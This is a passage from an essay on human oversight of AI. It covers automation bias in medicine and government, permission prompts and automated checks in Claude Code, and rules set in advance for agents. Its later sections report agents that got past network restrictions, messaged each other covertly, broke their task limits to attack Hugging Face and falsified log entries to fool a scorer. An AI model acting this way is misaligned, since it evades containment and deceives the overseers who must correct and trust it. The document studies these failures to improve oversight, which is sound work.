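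Two incidents in 2026 raise doubts about the part of this argument that relies on companies' incentives. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to contain its agents, yet they broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September another agent got past the restrictions on its internet access. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the ordinary security measures they recommend were missing or badly applied, and that people stopped the agents. They also never claimed that incentives were enough, since they want regulation to strengthen human control. But their view depends on such failures staying small enough for people to learn from them.

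Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, also wants AI to be a tool in human hands, but he concludes that some systems must not exist. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be extremely capable without being general or autonomous, and a self-driving car can be autonomous but do little besides drive. He thinks a system with a high degree of all three properties would take power away from its owners instead of giving it to them. In *Chapter 8*, Aguirre (2025) therefore proposes that strong institutions manage the powerful general systems that already exist, and that governments prohibit a runaway to superintelligence through an international agreement enforced largely by controlling AI chips.

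Aguirre argues that taking human command seriously leads to a development ban. If nobody could direct or stop a system once it existed, people's last real decision about it would be whether to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such restrictions, partly because they think limiting advanced AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Their main factual disagreement with Aguirre is over whether people with good tools and institutions can keep control of systems much more capable than themselves.

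## How well people oversee AI in experiments and at work

Human review of AI depends on people being able to tell when a system is wrong. Ben Green of the University of Michigan asked whether they can in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

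### Green's critique

Green's main objection is that people are bad at the job these policies give them. Police officers in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule software that assesses the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. It is hard to prove that a particular detention was a mistake, because nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released, but the racial gap at equal scores is stronger evidence of poor oversight.

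Green also objects that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld a man's sentence partly on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this contradictory, since courts have no reason to use a program that never changes a sentence. If COMPAS does change sentences, he argues, the court should have examined whether it was good enough instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

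Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which relies less on a human in the loop and more on a human in command. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing. Some uses, such as face recognition by police, would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most of the decisions that need little judgment, and would bar an untrustworthy one from decisions that need a lot. For cases in between, the agency would have to show by experiment that its staff decide better with the algorithm than without it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology.

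Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take up the critique in *Humanwashing*, which compares vague promises of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, or misleading environmental claims, and tells readers to ask for evidence that the human has any effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is less dismissive. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts that adding a person does not in itself prevent wrongful outcomes, but treats human involvement as one of several safeguards and lists conditions that oversight must meet.

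Green's own evidence is consistent with this position. He cites an evaluation which found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. It is therefore useful to ask when oversight works, and experiments can help answer that.

### Experiments with people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations did worse than the better of the two on decision-making tasks, but did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

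The first two rows of the table are examples from the meta-analysis, and the third is from a medical trial described below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing torn knee ligaments | 87% | 91% | 96% |

People made the AI's judgments of hotel reviews worse and its identification of birds better. The pooled results also show losses where the AI was better than people and gains where people were better.

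The averages do not support the inference by Wilson and colleagues that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose a new model raises the AI's own accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent and the accuracy of the AI and person together from 69 to 80 per cent. The person now lowers accuracy by 10 points instead of 4, yet the decisions are better than before. The case for requiring the person does weaken, as the reviewer calculation in the previous section also implies.

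The average result is encouraging for a hospital considering an AI assistant, which should compare its doctors' performance with and without one. A legislator considering whether to require a doctor's approval should instead compare the AI's performance with and without the doctor, and the average result is discouraging wherever the AI is already better than the doctor.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of those studies could have tested today's language models. Some newer results are similar. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised study, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement in decisions about patients' care. Stronger benefits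 may depend on training doctors to use the AI.

The knee trial is an exception to the average. In 2023, researchers in China reported on 40 clinicians who each diagnosed the same 200 MRI scans twice, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that the AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but that automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The exact figure was 132 out of 290, or 45.5 per cent.

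That percentage sounds alarming because it is a share of the few mistakes that remained with the AI's help. Across 8,000 diagnoses, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 132 times when the AI's advice was wrong, and a wrong answer to a right one 833 times when its advice was correct. A few of the 132 may be cases where a clinician judged the same scan differently two weeks later, regardless of the advice.

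The clinicians were good reviewers. The AI got 9.1 per cent of the diagnoses wrong, and the clinicians still reached the right answer in about two-thirds of those (c ≈ 0.67 in the notation of the previous section). When the AI was right, they went wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time (f ≈ 0.007). Their review therefore cut the error rate from 9.1 to 3.6 per cent. They could do this because they and the AI tended to fail on different scans. When working without AI, the clinicians correctly diagnosed 77 per cent of the cases that the AI got wrong.

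The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and none thought the AI had misled them. Employers therefore cannot detect automation bias in their reviewers by asking them.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get advice from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were about equally accurate. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, 66 per cent chose the model, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

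The chance to intervene made the students more willing to use the algorithm, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, although large errors are the ones an overseer most needs to correct. The students were not experts and the stakes were low, so the loss of accuracy may not be the same size among professionals. Still, the result supports part of Green's second objection, since oversight encouraged people to rely on a system without improving its results.

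Doctors do not always follow AI, either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial published in 2026, examined consultations in which a chatbot had questioned the patient beforehand and prepared material for the doctor. The researchers could barely do better than chance at telling from a doctor's notes whether the doctor had received this help. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's material wholesale, but weaker evidence that they oversaw it effectively. The notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and similar notes do not establish that a doctor would catch a dangerous mistake.

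### Breast screening, colonoscopy and public benefits

A Swedish trial called MASAI, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång of Lund University, provides some of the best evidence from routine care. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or lower, and two read those scoring 10.

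With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Their reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and false alarms hardly increased. According to results published in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that radiologists using AI had started to overlook many dangerous tumours. No group relied on AI alone, so the trial did not measure how much the radiologists added to the software.

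A 2025 study in Poland measured how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after they had started using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of procedures done without AI. This drop of 6 percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, is the fall in tumour detection mentioned in the first section.

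*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI. Critics also pointed out that the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tiredness or a different mix of patients might explain part of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, describes the evidence on skill loss as scarce and adds that some studies of everyday practice cast doubt on the benefit of the AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later. Their study covered only six doctors, but AI may teach beginners what to look for while making experienced doctors less attentive.

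The Swedish and Polish results are compatible. A clinic could find more tumours with AI than it did before adopting it, but fewer than before when the AI is switched off. The loss of skill would then matter mainly when the AI broke down or when a doctor had to judge whether it was right.

Reviewers in public offices have often done worse than radiologists. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were supposed to check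 the notices, but managers set targets that rewarded volume, and many staff processed them without a proper review.

These cases differ in the task, the feedback and the reviewer's authority. A radiologist sees the same mammogram as the software and can form a separate opinion, while the ETH students had little more than a short profile. In screening, further tests usually reveal within weeks whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and a register can pick up cases that appear later. A job adviser may never find out whether someone in the wrong category would have found work with more help. The radiologists could recall any woman they were worried about without a manager objecting. The oversight that worked had the advantage in all three respects, but no study has varied all three separately, so it is impossible to say which matters most.

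### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can be very strong, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
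|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The knee clinicians did far better. Researchers had shown them examples of the AI's mistakes before the test and warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low, whereas the radiologists had learned to trust the system during their first ten cases. This may explain part of the difference, though the tasks also differed. The mammogram figures come from a laboratory experiment with supposed AI advice, so they don't measure how often AI misleads radiologists at work. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a smaller gap in another medical experiment, in which clinicians were right 62.5 per cent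 of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent when it did not.

Rare errors are harder to notice than common ones. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. When half the pictures contained one, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent of them. The searchers had got used to finding nothing and gave up sooner. Someone reviewing an AI that makes one mistake in 100 decisions is in a similar position, which fits Bauer's argument that oversight weakens as systems improve.

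Time pressure makes oversight harder. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many still tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The EDPS gives the example of content moderators, who may have only seconds to decide whether content flagged by software is harmful. But speed does not always cause mistakes. The less specialised doctors in the knee trial cut their reading time from 16 to 9 seconds with AI, while their accuracy rose from 79 to 95.5 per cent.

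Reviewers also need information that does not come from the AI. The AI's explanation of its reasoning is not a reliable check, because a system that has misread a scan can give a plausible explanation of its misreading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an experiment in which a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine points when it also explained its predictions. EDPS describes a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations significantly reduced accuracy. An independent test result or a conversation with the patient would probably help more.

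A reviewer may spot an error and still not correct it. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official gets 10 points of blame for wrongly overriding the system but only 2 for following it into an error. An official who wants to minimise blame will override the system only if it is more than 83 per cent (10/12) likely to be wrong, and so will follow it when it is 70 per cent likely to be wrong.

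Some reviewers also put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. EDPS summarises experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals worked with either an AI designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to favour what they took to be the company's interests. Reviewers with enough time, information and authority can therefore still fail to protect applicants from discrimination.

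When oversight fails, the blame often falls on the person overseeing the system, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators criticised both her inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

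She was partly to blame, since she could have been watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, because it required long stretches of inactivity and then an instant reaction. Elish makes the same point about aviation emergencies, where the automation may hand control to a pilot at the worst moment.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false match by face recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Disciplining the officers may have been justified, but it did not improve the software or address the decision to buy it. Misplaced blame is therefore also a safety problem, because it leaves in place faults that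 can cause further errors.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Researchers have recommended many more remedies than they have tested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly presented remedies as recommendations or design principles and did not assess whether they worked.

One remedy researchers have tested is to require people to think before they see the AI's answer, as the previous section suggested for managers. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. However, participants rated the most effective designs worst, so an employer who asks staff which interface they prefer may end up with a less safe one.

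Warnings may help too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, report that people who knew an AI could be wrong picked up less of its bias. The same researchers had earlier found that people who worked with a biased AI could keep making its errors after they stopped using it, so a warning might also prevent some of these later errors.

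Results from hiring are more mixed. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants, people who checked the AI's assessments more intensively made better decisions. BrainFacts reports that showing people ratings on several factors instead of one overall score helped. Emphasising to people that they were responsible for the final decision made no difference, which raises doubts about laws that rely on making a named person responsible.

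A reviewer who distrusts everything will also overturn correct decisions, so more suspicion is not always better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* calls the goal trust calibration, which means scrutinizing advice more when it is more likely to be wrong.

A system could support this by hiding its least reliable answers. In the knee trial, hiding the answers most likely to mislead would have reduced automation bias by an estimated 41.7 per cent. But this estimate combines each clinician's answers from the two rounds, and no clinician worked that way. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found in another simulation that withholding doubtful predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but showing every prediction was better when the AI was more accurate. Both results are promising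 enough to justify a trial with real users.

There is some indirect evidence that adding a second reviewer helps. MASAI used two radiologists for the mammograms with the highest risk scores, but it tested the whole arrangement, so the second radiologist's contribution is unknown. Two reviewers who see the same AI suggestion may make the same mistake. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were wrong 54.5 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If two of them erred independently, both would be wrong in about 30 per cent of such cases. The actual rate would probably be higher, because the suggestion pushes both in the same direction. Hiding the AI's answer from one of them should reduce this problem, but it would add work.

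EDPS adopts four conditions for the reviewer's job from earlier research. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's output, the freedom to disagree with it and the intention to protect the people affected. These conditions help identify what went wrong in past cases. The Polish job advisers had a way to intervene but often lacked the information and the freedom, while Robodebt's targets gave staff the wrong intentions. EDPS also recommends enough time for review and decent working conditions, but it supports these recommendations mainly with examples of failure. Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing an office that adopted all of these measures with a similar office that did not.

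Faas and colleagues propose 12 considerations for designing oversight jobs and the software that reviewers use. Participants in their workshops wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, meaningful work, and contact with other reviewers. Some preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or focus on borderline cases instead of checking everything. The advice is sensible for keeping people motivated, but the workshops did not measure whether following it would help reviewers catch more errors.

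Green's proposal to test oversight before relying on it deserves priority, because it would show whether any of the other remedies works in a particular workplace. He suggests experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system, followed by monitoring once it is in use. Monitoring is difficult when errors are rare. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, an agency must examine about 100,000 decisions to find 100 errors. It could instead plant 100 known errors among ordinary cases. If reviewers caught 60 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, which measures how alert the screeners are and gives them something to find. An office that decides on benefits would have to remove the planted errors before they affected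 anyone, and also count how often reviewers overturned correct decisions.

People probably need regular practice without AI to keep their skills, but if AI improves their work, their results will be worse during that practice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors find adenomas in 30 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 25 per cent without it. If they did one procedure in ten without AI, the overall rate would fall to 29.5 per cent, so they would find adenomas in five fewer patients per 1,000 procedures. That might be worth accepting if it prevented a decline like the one in Poland. But nobody knows whether one procedure in ten would be enough, and the patients examined without AI would have good reason to object. Practising on recorded or simulated cases would avoid that objection, if the skill carried over to real ones.

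## Human oversight of fast, numerous or superhuman systems

Most people in these experiments were judging advice, which they could reconsider before acting. An AI agent keeps working while its overseer thinks, so by the time someone has understood one step, the agent may have taken fifty more that depend on it.

### Speed and volume

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much human overseers may have to read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct it from OpenAI's records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages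 and files in about five days. About 700 later joined the attack.

At 30 seconds a message, one reader would need about 580 hours, or almost 15 working weeks. Five readers on duty around the clock could have kept up, but only if they had known where to look. The messages sat in a store of about 20 million entries, which would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work to read at the same speed. Thirty seconds is also optimistic, because the messages were hard to interpret without a lot of context.

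People did notice something before the attack, though. The calendar below combines Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) with Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
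| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents moving through the network and let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaked, and OpenAI did not know about it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected its own data |
| 19 July | An internal tool at OpenAI raised another alarm |
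| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |

A person had plenty of time to intervene in the two weeks between the alarm on 27 June and the start of the peak, so the first failure was one of judgment. Speed mattered mainly later. On 11 July hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours, too quickly for a committee that needed a day to meet. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the message board soon took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

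OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the report, objects that "could" is too mild, because nobody should dismiss agents that message each other or reach the internet. The objection seems right at least about the internet access, which broke an explicit restriction. How bad the decision of 27 June was depends partly on how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless, since people who see many false alarms learn to ignore them.

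### Approving one action at a time

Requiring an agent to ask permission before it acts gives a human the chance to stop an attack instead of discovering it afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can request permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

Most commands are safe, so that figure does not prove carelessness. Anthropic commissioned a more informative experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task. Once in each session, the text of a permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A separate AI classifier that examined each command blocked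 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 per cent, and did not get worse as sessions went on.

The testers and the automated check also tended to miss the same commands. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding human approval would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust the automated check, so an independent repeat of this study would help. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer whose employer's database is at stake. The comparison also leaves out safe commands that the check blocks by mistake. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4 per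 cent of those with the automated check. But people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work, which would make the two groups hard to compare.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans for whole tasks but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or efficiency rather than safety. Still, the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones.

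### When the reviewer cannot judge the work

A programmer who reads a command to delete a folder knows what it will do. But suppose an AI system proposes a change to how a company trains its next model, and no employee can follow the reasoning behind the change. A reviewer could study the proposal for a week and still not know whether it was good, so their decision to approve or refuse it would not depend on whether it was safe.

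Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it creates. A reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong decisions overturns the same share of each, and so helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer overturns 10 per cent of decisions at random, the error rate rises to 14 per cent. This reviewer would do best to approve everything, but then their approval would show only that they trust the AI.

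It can be reasonable to trust work that one cannot judge directly. Few patients can judge a surgeon's technique, so they rely on professional examinations, the opinions of other surgeons and the hospital's results. A company could rely on an AI system's track record in the same way. But a record built on small tasks is weak evidence of how the system will behave on a much larger one, and a system better than every human expert has no human peers who could vouch for it.

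Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof, working with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem connected with prime numbers. Common Dreams noted at the time that the claim was unverified. Mathematicians who could never have found such a proof may still be able to check it step by step, and software can check a proof written in a formal language. People could therefore still oversee mathematics even if AI systems became superhuman at it. No comparable procedure exists for checking a new training method or an economic policy, whose faults may appear only after people have adopted it.

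### AI that checks AI

If people cannot read or understand enough, other AI systems might do it for them. Anthropic's automated check is a simple example that seems to work well, at least on commands that a person would recognise as dangerous. Testers can also measure its weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic improved the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

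Investigating the Hugging Face attack was much harder, because Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) They spent about $400,000 in computing credits on AI agents that searched the material and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked this work but admit they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent". These agents made errors that nobody caught for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

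The analysis also involved a conflict of interest, because the agents doing it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They still think an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

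Another model could review the checking model's work, but two models from the same developer may miss the same dangers, much as two radiologists may when both see the same AI suggestion. Planting errors would show which dangers the two models catch, but only if humans can imitate those dangers realistically.

### Rules set in advance

People can also do most of their overseeing before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with the example of a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every reply, but if she only looked at overall patterns, she might miss it sending unpublished results to a journalist.

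She therefore writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. For instance, the agent might decline routine invitations by itself but have to consult her about anything from a journalist. Afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda. She can still intervene while the agent is working, but the agenda settles beforehand what should trigger this.

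Managers delegate to employees in much the same way, by setting goals and limits and judging the result. But an employee learns much of what the manager cares about from colleagues, and the manager can ask whether the employee understands why a rule matters. An AI agent may answer that question well and still act in ways that don't match its answer, so its overseer has to specify far more.

An agenda can fail because the group leader forgets a rule, the system misinterprets it, the agent breaks it, or the leader overlooks the breach when she reads the logs. At Hugging Face, the agents broke a rule they had understood. Their instructions limited them to one specified weakness in each exercise, and they discussed this limit at length and went to great trouble to get around it. They also joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task.

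Reading the logs afterwards would not have been entirely reliable either. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined. The experiments were small, and the false entries were aimed at an automated scoring system, apparently not at people. But an overseer who relies on inspection needs logs that the agent cannot alter.

Rules set in advance therefore need enforcement that works without the agent's cooperation, such as a network that is actually closed. OpenAI's network was not closed, and one of its own teams had seen this in late May. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

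One clear advantage of the proposal over reviewing each action is that it assigns responsibility better. Baum and colleagues hold whoever sets the agenda answerable for what the agent does, even without fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. That person owes an explanation but does not automatically deserve punishment. This is fairer than blaming a reviewer who had 15 seconds for each decision, as long as the person who sets the agenda also has the power to keep the agent switched off.

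### Approval for irreversible acts

A narrower proposal requires human review only for actions that can't be undone. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which five are irreversible. Reviewing all of them at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, while reviewing only the five would take less than an hour, even at ten minutes each.

Claude Code already works partly like this. Its automated check looks for commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from shutting down about 2,000 running units of software, which would have destroyed unfinished training work from hundreds of processors. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user about everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer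 in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* instead leaves all his own coding to the automated check but reviews each comment that Claude makes on other people's code.

Reducing the number of requests probably isn't enough. Anthropic's testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had little reason to be tired. A person who approves an irreversible act would also need a plain description of what it would destroy, and enough time to think. A fairly cheap experiment could show whether this would raise the share of dangerous commands caught from about 17 per cent to 50 or to 90.

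Someone must also decide which acts are irreversible. Deleting the only copy of a file clearly is. But an agent can also do serious harm through a long series of steps that can each be undone. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, agents tried to create accounts and requested access to private data, and neither step is irreversible or even unusual. Limits on an agent's total activity, such as how many accounts it may open or how much data it may move in a day, would catch some of these cases.

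### Why companies remove the human

All of these arrangements take time, so companies have a reason to drop them. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted the automated check complete about 25 per cent more pieces of code than others. Busier teams may be more likely to adopt it, so the check may not explain the whole difference. If the figure is right, a company that stops approving each action does in 12 months what takes a more careful rival 15.

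A company that removes human approval gets faster immediately, but the danger may stay hidden for years. Suppose that removing it gives a company a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. If 50 companies do it, about 49 will probably get through the first year without one, and managers at other companies will see 49 faster competitors.

In SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), Jason Bloomberg, who advises companies on technology, supports limits on what agents may do, compulsory delays and approval by several people. He thinks none of these is sufficient because they slow down systems that the business wants to speed up, and he predicts that "the business will win and governance will suffer". He gives no data, but users' behaviour fits his prediction. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission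 requests, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands of a certain kind.

Those users may simply have found the requests annoying, so the figures do not show that competition was the cause. They also suggest that an automated check does not always replace a careful human. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted the automated check because its engineers were tired of permission requests and were starting to bypass them, so the realistic alternative for those engineers was no check at all.

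The incentive matters most in AI research, where a faster developer may also get better tools for the next round. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's figures suggest that people still do a good deal of the work. Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks completed by OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention. Both companies' figures measure who does the work and give little indication of how carefully anyone checks it.

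Some developers say openly that they cannot resist this pressure alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. This makes sense if they think they would lose by being careful first, but a sceptic could answer that a leading company also gains from rules that hold its competitors back. Asking for restraint is easier than practising it, though OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will sometimes stop after a serious incident.

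### The dispute over "handoverism"

The three limits on oversight raise the question of whether people should try to stay in charge at all. Critics call the idea of letting AI systems take over "handoverism". On 25 November 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises it as the belief that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

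An Axios follow-up in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) cites a company slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it received full corporate approval. An old slide and anonymous accounts may show what some employees have thought, but they are weak evidence of what the company plans.

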